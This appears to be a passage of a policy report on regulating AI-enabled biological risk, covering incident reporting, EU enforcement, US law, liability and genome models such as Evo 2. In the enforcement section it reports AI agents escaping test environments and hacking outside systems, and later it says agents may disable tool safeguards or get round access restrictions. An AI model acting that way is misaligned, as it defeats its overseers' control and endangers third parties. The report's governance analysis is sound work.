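Near misses are a bigger gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or by a model out of its developer's control. It requires no harm only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a user got past the safeguards and obtained serious help with a pathogen, but had not yet hurt anyone, the incident would not meet the definition. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the weeks of conversations about bird flu that it stopped, and it made the case public by choice.

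Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because there are too few crashes to learn enough from. There is even more reason to do this for AI-enabled biological attacks, since none have happened. A duty to report serious near misses confidentially would give regulators cases to study before a disaster occurs.

Companies will report freely only if they don't expect a report to be used against them. The Code therefore states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this with European rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction. It cautions, however, that the principle has yet to be proven in practice.

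### Publishing enough without publishing too much

California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's amended law is largely similar.

In most fields, a good safety report gives enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test. For biological weapons, that detail would include the questions the model answered well, the points where it corrected an expert's mistake and the phrasing that got past its filters, all of which could help someone misuse the model. Leaving this out and stating only that the risk is acceptable makes the report safe to publish, but readers then have no way to check its conclusion.

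Cybersecurity researchers can reduce the risk of publishing a software flaw by telling the maker first and waiting for the repair. There is no equivalent repair for people's vulnerability to a pathogen, and a vaccine may take months or years to develop. Details that are harmless in a report on hacking a few months after the event may therefore stay dangerous for much longer in a report on pathogens.

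SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which preserves the evidence. A redaction could hide a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing test result, and no California official routinely reads the full text. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from models used inside the company, but the attorney general would normally need to open an investigation to get more.

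The European arrangement is better in this respect, since the AI Office gets unredacted documents and the AI Act requires officials to keep them confidential. But the AI Office has to store the hazardous information securely and employ people who can tell, for example, whether a model's answers about virology are correct or merely plausible.

Trusted evaluators can check a company's claims without publishing the evidence. A small group of vetted specialists tests the model under secure conditions, then publishes its conclusions and a general description of its methods. Readers must then trust the evaluators instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluators can choose their own tests and publish unfavorable results. OpenAI offers a $50,000 bounty to vetted applicants who try to break its biosafety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times. The bounty should help OpenAI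 find weaknesses, but the public learns little from the testers' work because OpenAI selects and pays them.

Without helping anyone make a weapon, a public report could still give the number and type of tests, the threshold the developer set beforehand, how the results compared with it, the evaluators' names, and any disagreement between them and the developer.

### Employees and auditors

An employee may know that a redaction hides a bad result. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting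 channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The whistleblower protection covers a biologist on the safety team but may not cover a software engineer who happens to see the same test results. New York's act has no comparable section, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

In Europe, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 of gaps in legal protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute. They asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous reports. The Office launched one in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A secure channel matters more here than in most industries because an employee who takes a biological test result to a newspaper may expose the public to the danger they want to reveal.

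Audits, unlike whistleblowing, don't depend on somebody noticing a problem and risking their career to report it. Illinois goes furthest of the three states by requiring outside audits from 1 January 2028. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, though the state passed further laws on AI auditors in 2026.

An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. In the earlier example of two companies with identical test results, the one with the laxer threshold could pass an honest audit. Someone who can question the threshold itself, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, has to judge whether it is strict enough.

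Auditing biological risk also takes an unusual mix of skills. A large accounting firm can check records and interview staff, but it needs virologists to judge whether the developer's tests were demanding enough, and some of those virologists may need a security clearance to see the results. Developers, government institutes and non-profits already compete for the same few people. Illinois's 2028 start date gives the profession some time to grow.

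### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes technical dialogue with companies as its first choice, with formal powers held in reserve in case dialogue fails (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the Commission again named CBRN incidents among the main risks when those powers began.

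The Commission moved from dialogue to formal requests within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Much of this first wave therefore concerned copyright and documentation rather than catastrophic harm.

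Attention then shifted to hacking by AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined anyone.

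The dispute has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models still in testing, which matters for biology too. Some lawyers argue that it does not. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. An escaped hacking agent can meet that condition within minutes. But if a researcher quietly uses an unreleased model for dangerous biology inside the company, the condition isn't met until somebody falls ill. California covers this case more clearly, because its definition of catastrophic risk is not limited to deployed models, and large developers must normally report to the state on internal use every three months.

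Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity but warned that powerful models could later help develop biological weapons or fall into terrorists' hands, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Putting cybersecurity first is reasonable after a summer of hacking incidents, but it means that the AI Office's scrutiny of biological risk is largely untested.

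Staffing may limit that scrutiny more than the law does. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, it has to rely on the companies' evidence or on contractors.

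The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out how companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint if they think its provider has broken the rules. For example, a firm selling laboratory software might well notice that an update had weakened a model's safeguards against biological misuse. Academic researchers and members of the public have no equivalent right to complain.

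### Liability and insurance

Even without an AI statute, courts could in principle give developers a financial reason to prevent attacks by making them compensate the victims of any attack their models made possible. Insurers might then demand good safeguards before offering cover, and charge more to companies that lacked them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* cites lawsuits that already test developers' responsibility for what users do, including a case from British Columbia alleging that OpenAI failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting.

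Liability is attractive because no official has to specify the right safeguard in advance. The company knows its model best and can look for the cheapest way to reduce the danger. But victims of a biological attack would struggle to prove what caused their loss. One company may have supplied the model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory equipment, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative stresses that none of them sees the whole project. The harm may also cross borders, leaving courts in several countries to decide whose law applies.

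Civil courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and require the claimant to show that the answer is more likely than not "no". The Massachusetts laboratory trial gives some convenient numbers for seeing how demanding that is. Suppose that 6.6 per cent of would-be attackers succeed with the internet alone, and that a model doubles their odds, which raises the success rate to 12.3 per cent. The share of successful attackers who needed the model is:

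(12.3 − 6.6) / 12.3 = 46 per cent

The claimant would narrowly lose if this were the only evidence, even though the model had nearly doubled the number of successful attacks. If the model tripled the odds, the success rate would be 17.4 per cent:

(17.4 − 6.6) / 17.4 = 62 per cent

Now the claimant would win. A transcript showing the model solving a problem that had stalled the attacker for months would be much better evidence than any average. But the attacker may have deleted it, or used an open-weight model that left no record with the developer. The developer would also argue that someone else's deliberate crime broke the chain of responsibility, and a court would have to decide how foreseeable the crime was.

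The scale of the loss is a separate obstacle. Imagine a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a developer's model leads to it, and a developer with $50 billion in assets:

expected loss to society = $1 trillion / 10,000 = $100 million a year

most the developer can expect to pay = $50 billion / 10,000 = $5 million a year

A safeguard that halved the probability of the harm would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the company. If it cost $20 million, the company would have no financial reason to buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly, because bankruptcy caps the penalty at a small fraction of the harm.

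Insurance can't easily cover the difference. Insurers do well with many small, independent losses such as house fires, whose frequency they can estimate from past claims. A pandemic would produce enormous claims everywhere at once, and insurers have no record of AI-enabled attacks from which to calculate a premium. Governments have stepped in before when private cover ran out. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and limits their liability beyond that. A similar scheme for AI developers would at least compensate some victims. It would also shift part of the risk to taxpayers, giving them a strong reason to want inspections.

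Liability therefore seems most useful for accidents of moderate size with a clear record of who did what. For mass-casualty weapons, liability can support rules that apply before harm occurs, but it is a poor replacement for them.

### American federal policy since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a binding federal rule. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and red-team test results to the government. The order defined these models partly by the risk that they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire CBRN weapons. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

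Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured lighter regulation but also addressed biological risks. It warned that the most powerful systems might bring new risks of weapons development, and assigned the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate those systems in partnership with developers. It did not oblige any developer to submit a model. The plan also proposed stricter conditions on buying synthetic DNA with federal research money.

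Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (June 2026) reported that the effort had stalled in the courts. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so California's law stayed in force.

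In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that it saw as too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) lists the framework's priorities as children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not safeguards against biological or chemical weapons.

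Trump's next order, Executive Order 14409, came a few days before the House discussion draft of 4 June. It directed agencies to counter cybersecurity threats from AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The order's review of models is voluntary and covers only cyber risk, so a company could take part fully without showing the government anything about its model's abilities in virology.

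On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". As under the state laws, each company writes its own controls and somebody checks whether it follows them. But a company that abandons the accord faces only criticism, not the civil penalty it can face under SB 53 for not following its own controls.

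### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption is Congress's power to override state law with federal law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. The Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but pre-emption was proposed again within a year, this time alongside federal duties.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems every six months. Broadband Breakfast puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per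 day. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws.

The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its requirements include incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the act would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control.

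Supporters of pre-emption want companies to face one set of rules instead of 50. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warned of falling behind China. Opponents doubt that Congress would act quickly enough after blocking state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called state lawmakers a "backstop" during two decades of congressional delay, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any attempt to restrict the states' ability to regulate, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

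The case for a national rule is stronger for weapons than for most AI questions, because contagious diseases cross state lines and federal agencies hold classified knowledge that a good test may require. State laws differ less than complaints about a patchwork imply, since the three states use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main question is whether the federal duties are at least as strong as the ones they replace. Under the June draft, the audits and the broadest limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would have left companies preparing for a new round of state legislation.

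Some federal proposals would not put a ceiling on state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would override state laws only where they conflict with its own provisions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Since Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him.

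As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and the new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. New York's and Illinois's laws are therefore likely to take effect on 1 January.

### Government testers without legal powers

CAISI, founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary agreements. It has an advantage over private evaluators because, as a government body, it can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But it cannot stop a developer from declining a test or releasing a model before testing is finished. The June draft would have given the centre a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years. MeriTalk describes the centre's proposed work as evaluations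 and voluntary guidelines, so the draft would not have made it a licensing authority.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in much the same legal position, since it needs a company's permission to examine a model, but it has more money. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The Code's chairs cited it as an example for Brussels because it recruits experts directly from the leading companies, at salaries that are unusually high for government. The AI Office can compel a company to give it access to a model but, unlike the institute, is short of people to examine it.

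Companies have reasons to agree to government tests, which can reveal dangers they missed and reassure customers and ministers. These reasons weaken when a test threatens to delay an important release, which is when an independent check would be most valuable. A law could require developers above the compute threshold to give a government tester access before release, but not let the tester block it. The public would then at least know that someone outside the company had examined the model.

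The same October announcement created the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government calls the first dedicated organisation of its kind. According to the official text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Inspecting chatbots is not among them. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

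Better detection and faster vaccines would limit the damage from any outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, including an attack by someone using an open-weight model that no company was monitoring. The lab is less suited to judging whether its donors' models are safe, because it will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for up to two-thirds of its initial resources. The government would be wise to keep that job at the AI Security Institute.

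### China's frameworks

China regulates public chatbots more directly than the United States does. Since 2023, providers whose services can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public, including about politics. Chemical and biological weapons are covered mostly in guidance that is not legally binding.

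China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training material. The second warned that extremists might assemble the relevant knowledge using models that look up outside documents while answering. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar weakness in filtered models.

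The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It lists biological threats among its main risks and uses two levels of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and developers should not let any model cross a "red line". This approach is much like that of the American companies' policies and has the same weakness, because no outside body has to confirm whether a model has crossed a line.

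The Chinese documents therefore describe the danger in terms familiar to policymakers in the EU and California. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, so a regulator in Beijing could punish a company for misjudging a model's biological abilities but could not recall the model.

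## Models trained on genetic sequences

Anyone can download Evo 2, as with the leading Chinese chatbots, but hardly any of the rules for large chatbots apply to it. Legislators wrote those rules with language models in mind, and Evo 2 does not process human language.

### What Evo 2 learns and produces

DNA is a long chain of nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. During training, Evo 2 predicts each next letter in stretches of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of text. It is given no definition of a gene, but organisms with badly broken genes tend to die out, so the sequences that survive contain patterns. A model that predicts these sequences well has learned something about which sequences work.

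The probability that the model gives to a whole sequence is the product of its predictions for the individual letters:

P(sequence) = P(letter 1) × P(letter 2, given letter 1) × P(letter 3, given letters 1 and 2) × …

Researchers can use this to judge a mutation by comparing the mutated sequence with the normal one:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(normal sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation is damaging. The Arc Institute reported that Evo 2 could distinguish harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

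Evo 2 can use the same predictions to generate new DNA sequences. A researcher supplies the start of a sequence, and the model continues it one letter at a time. The output is only text, so someone still has to choose which of many sequences are worth trying, obtain the physical DNA and test it in living cells.

### Sixteen working viruses

In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford did this for entire viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, they describe using Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their starting point was ΦX174, a well-studied virus of the gut bacterium E. coli, and they gave the models extra training on its relatives. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses:

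16 / 300 = 5.3 per cent

Some of the 16 viruses outgrew natural ΦX174 in competition. A mixture of them also overcame resistance in bacterial strains that ΦX174 could not infect. This is promising for doctors who want to use bacteriophages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The experiment provides much less evidence about viruses that infect people. ΦX174 has 11 genes and about 5,400 genetic letters, compared with about 30,000 letters in the virus that causes Covid-19. A human virus also has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another. Nearly 95 per cent of the designs failed, which hardly matters when a laboratory can quickly check hundreds of them in harmless bacteria, but no comparable test exists for whether a design would spread among people. King and colleagues were also experts working from one of the best understood viruses.

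As a voluntary precaution, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Further training may partly restore the capabilities that such filtering removes, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers.

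The result does dispose of one reassuring argument, that no model could design a whole genome that worked.

### Above one compute threshold and below the others

The formula for training compute gives a rough figure for Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. President Trump revoked the order about a month before Evo 2's release. The model's training compute was only 22 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 2 per cent of the threshold in the American state laws.

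ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, shows how badly compute can sort these models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to its smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and give a training set of 771 billion tokens. Those numbers do not fit together:

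6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) = 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) attributes the higher figure to the largest version, which is almost certainly correct. The correction matters because the small version is the one anyone can download.

| Model | Parameters | Approximate training compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
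| Evo 2, large version | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Anyone |
| Evo 2, medium version | 7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Too close to call | No | Anyone |
| ESM3, large version | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Users of the company's servers |
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass through the data | No | No | Anyone, under licence terms |

A threshold of 10^23 would therefore cover the large ESM3 but not the small one. The developer can monitor the use of only the large model. The medium Evo 2 is so close to the threshold that whether it is covered would depend on how its developers calculated its training compute.

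### Is a biological model "general-purpose"?

Even with a lower compute threshold, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk would apply to these models only if they were general-purpose. They would have to display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for building into other products. ESM3 easily meets the last condition. A user gives it what they know about a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest, which other software can then rank or check.

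Under Recital 98 of the Act, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision, roughly by predicting hidden parts of that data. Every model in the table meets the size threshold. Qureshi and colleagues also point out that Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests that a model trained on genetic sequences can count as general-purpose, though the mention might only cover chatbots that can also read DNA.

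The Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, suggest that a model trained only on genetic sequences is not a general-purpose model. Under their indicative test, a general-purpose model is one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the definition include those that play chess or simulate the weather.

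Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes two ways around this. One is to treat DNA and protein sequences as languages, since the guidelines do not specify human language and Nvidia has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life". The other is to use a separate paragraph of the guidelines, which covers models that fail the usual test but "exceptionally" display significant generality. Hopkins argues that ESM3 can store knowledge and reason across several aspects of proteins, and that biological models combine unusually well because one model's output is often a suitable input for another.

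The first argument takes the comparison of sequences to language too literally. Language matters in the guidelines because people use it for nearly everything, from legal advice to meeting summaries, and protein sequences have no such range of uses. The second argument is better, because a model that scores mutations and writes genomes for organisms from bacteria to humans does perform distinct tasks. However, these tasks all belong to one science, and the exclusion of weather models suggests that the Commission would not consider that range broad enough.

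Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 in practice. The question remains open in principle because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Even if Evo 2 counted as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, it would be classed as having systemic risk only if the Commission designated it, because it is below 10^25 FLOP. Until then, the Act's exemptions for open-source models would remove several of the duties that apply to general-purpose models. The Act does not cover models built solely for scientific research.

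Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers.
- It could rewrite the guidelines so that generality within one scientific field is sufficient.
- Legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model that is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls, which do not currently list the weights of biological models.

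They consider designation the easiest short-term option and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. An amendment would take much longer but seems the soundest of the four options, because officials could assess whether a model is dangerous without first deciding whether protein sequences count as language.

### The proposed European Biotech Act

The Commission has meanwhile proposed a separate procedure. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a draft regulation of 16 December 2025, is mostly about helping European biotechnology companies bring products to market faster. It also contains a chapter on misuse, which deals largely with screening sales of synthetic DNA. But the draft also recognises that biological models outside the AI Act can pose "biological systemic risk", and provides for it in stages:

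1. An Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, monitors what biological models can do, working with the scientists and companies that develop them.
2. If the group finds that a model outside the AI Act poses biological systemic risk, it sends the Commission a "qualified alert" with the facts behind it.
3. The Commission and the member states must then take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks".

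If the AI Act covers the model, the group instead informs the Act's scientific panel, which may alert the AI Office. A model could then no longer escape attention just because lawyers disagreed about its category.

The procedure is weaker once an alert arrives. Article 53 gives the Commission and national governments duties to respond, but gives none to developers. The Commission must propose ways to reduce the risk, which may include new regulation, so the article partly leaves the rules to be decided later. If a university published a worrying model openly, the experts might not issue an alert until thousands of people had copied it.

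The European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act without an impact assessment, citing political urgency. It produced its supporting analysis, *Commission Staff Working Document European Biotech Act* (2026), about five months later.

As of December 2026, the provisions on AI models remain a proposal. In June the draft regulation was still waiting to be translated into all the EU's languages before formal scrutiny could begin, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. The Council of the EU agreed a position on biotechnology that month, but it concerned a companion directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026).

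### Controlling data and access

Regulators could also control the data used to train biological models. Genome sequences have been public for decades and nobody can withdraw them. Data that link changes in a pathogen's genes to changes in its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads, are much scarcer because they come from slow and expensive experiments. A model trained on these data could be far more useful to an attacker than one trained only on sequences.

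In 2026, researchers including Bloomfield and Pannu proposed "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*, analogous to laboratory safety levels. Officials and scientists would first identify the few kinds of new data that could give a model dangerous capabilities, and all other data would stay open. Researchers seeking restricted data would have to prove who they were and why they needed it. For the most hazardous data, they might have to work on a secure computer system that prevented them from taking copies.

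This approach does not restrict most biologists or require predicting which models will be dangerous. It needs international agreement, though, because a database in one country can publish data that another country restricts. In 2025, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a complementary "if-then" strategy. If someone collected a data set that could enable a particular dangerous ability, officials would start checking models for that ability.

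Developers can also manage access to a finished model. EvolutionaryScale has published the smallest version of ESM3 but offers the two larger ones only through its own servers, with safety filters. This compromise seems reasonable if the larger versions are much more capable at dangerous tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues note that all three have the same core functions and expect the larger ones to do better mainly on harder problems. A university group may lack spare servers and staff to check applications for access, so a public body would probably have to host its model.

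Both approaches require somebody to decide which tools deserve attention. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to do this in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Webster and colleagues, 2025). They assessed 57 leading tools for capabilities that could assist misuse, as well as for how mature and accessible they were, and placed 13 in the category needing most urgent attention:

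13 / 57 = 23 per cent

Eight of the 13 were fully open. Such an index depends on expert judgement and goes out of date with each new release, but it is a much better guide than compute because it can distinguish a small model that helps redesign viruses from a large one that predicts the shape of harmless enzymes.

### Design on a computer and the American research policy

The US government's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which Trump ordered in May 2025, also leaves purely computational design largely outside its ban. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dangerous ones could make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. Using a model to propose a change that would help a pathogen spread generally would not break the policy, although making that change in a laboratory could.

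There are decent reasons to treat computational work differently from laboratory work. A digital design can't infect anyone, and vaccine researchers need to predict dangerous mutations before they appear. But a file can be copied around the world in seconds, far more easily than a laboratory sample can be shared. It would make sense for research institutions to review a computational project before publication if its output describes something that the policy would forbid them to make.

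### When an agent operates the tools

Biological models have so far been hard to use, so most of their users have been scientists. Users often have to work from a command line, prepare the input correctly, write small programs and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum argues that AI agents can take over much of this work. RAND had already found in tests that agents could choose such tools and begin to operate them.

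An agent could run several biological models in sequence for an expert, passing designs from one to the next and discarding the poor ones. It might also bypass access restrictions, because a capable coding agent may be able to approximate a closed tool from published papers and open software. RAND experiments that the Forum cites suggest that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

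An agent that uses Evo 2 combines a general-purpose model regulated by the AI Act with a biological model that the Act probably does not cover. The EU's Code of Practice requires testers to give a general-purpose model tools like those its users will have. A company that sells an agent for scientific work may therefore have to examine what the agent can do with Evo 2, although Evo 2's own developers never had to run such a test. This regulates the biological model only indirectly, but it covers the users who most need help using it.

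The American state laws are harder to apply because their exception for combined software depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm. Suppose an agent operated a biological model for a novice who then caused a disaster. The agent's developer could argue that the biological model supplied the dangerous design and the agent only operated the software. But the novice may not have been able to make the attempt without that help, and a court could reasonably call it a material contribution.

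Monitoring also has to change for agents. Companies monitor chatbots mainly by checking questions and answers, but an agent's warning signs may be spread across tool calls, programs and data requests that each look routine. The Forum recommends separate monitoring for agents, along with extra authorisation and human review for riskier work. Its members sell the agents, so they have an interest in standards they can meet, but they are also the only ones who can see what their agents are doing. These measures do not cover an expert who runs an open biological model directly.

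### The case against strict rules

Most biological models come from academic groups that publish them for other scientists to use and check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that only 3 per cent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. This is alarming if the models are dangerous, but it also means a broad rule would disrupt many projects. A large company can employ a department to write risk reports, whereas a small academic group would more likely stop publishing its model.

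The benefits are already large. AlphaFold's protein predictions earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and researchers worldwide use them to study diseases and look for drugs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025) describes risks as well as extraordinary potential benefits, including better healthcare and new medicines.

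The evidence of danger is thinner. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can matter without enabling an attack by itself. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. If it raised the chance of success at each of the four by a fifth, and the steps were independent, the overall chance would double:

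1.2^4 = 2.07

But an attacker who began with a one in 10,000 chance of success would still have only about a two in 10,000 chance. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and that their chain combines getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. A protein model helps least with those three tasks.

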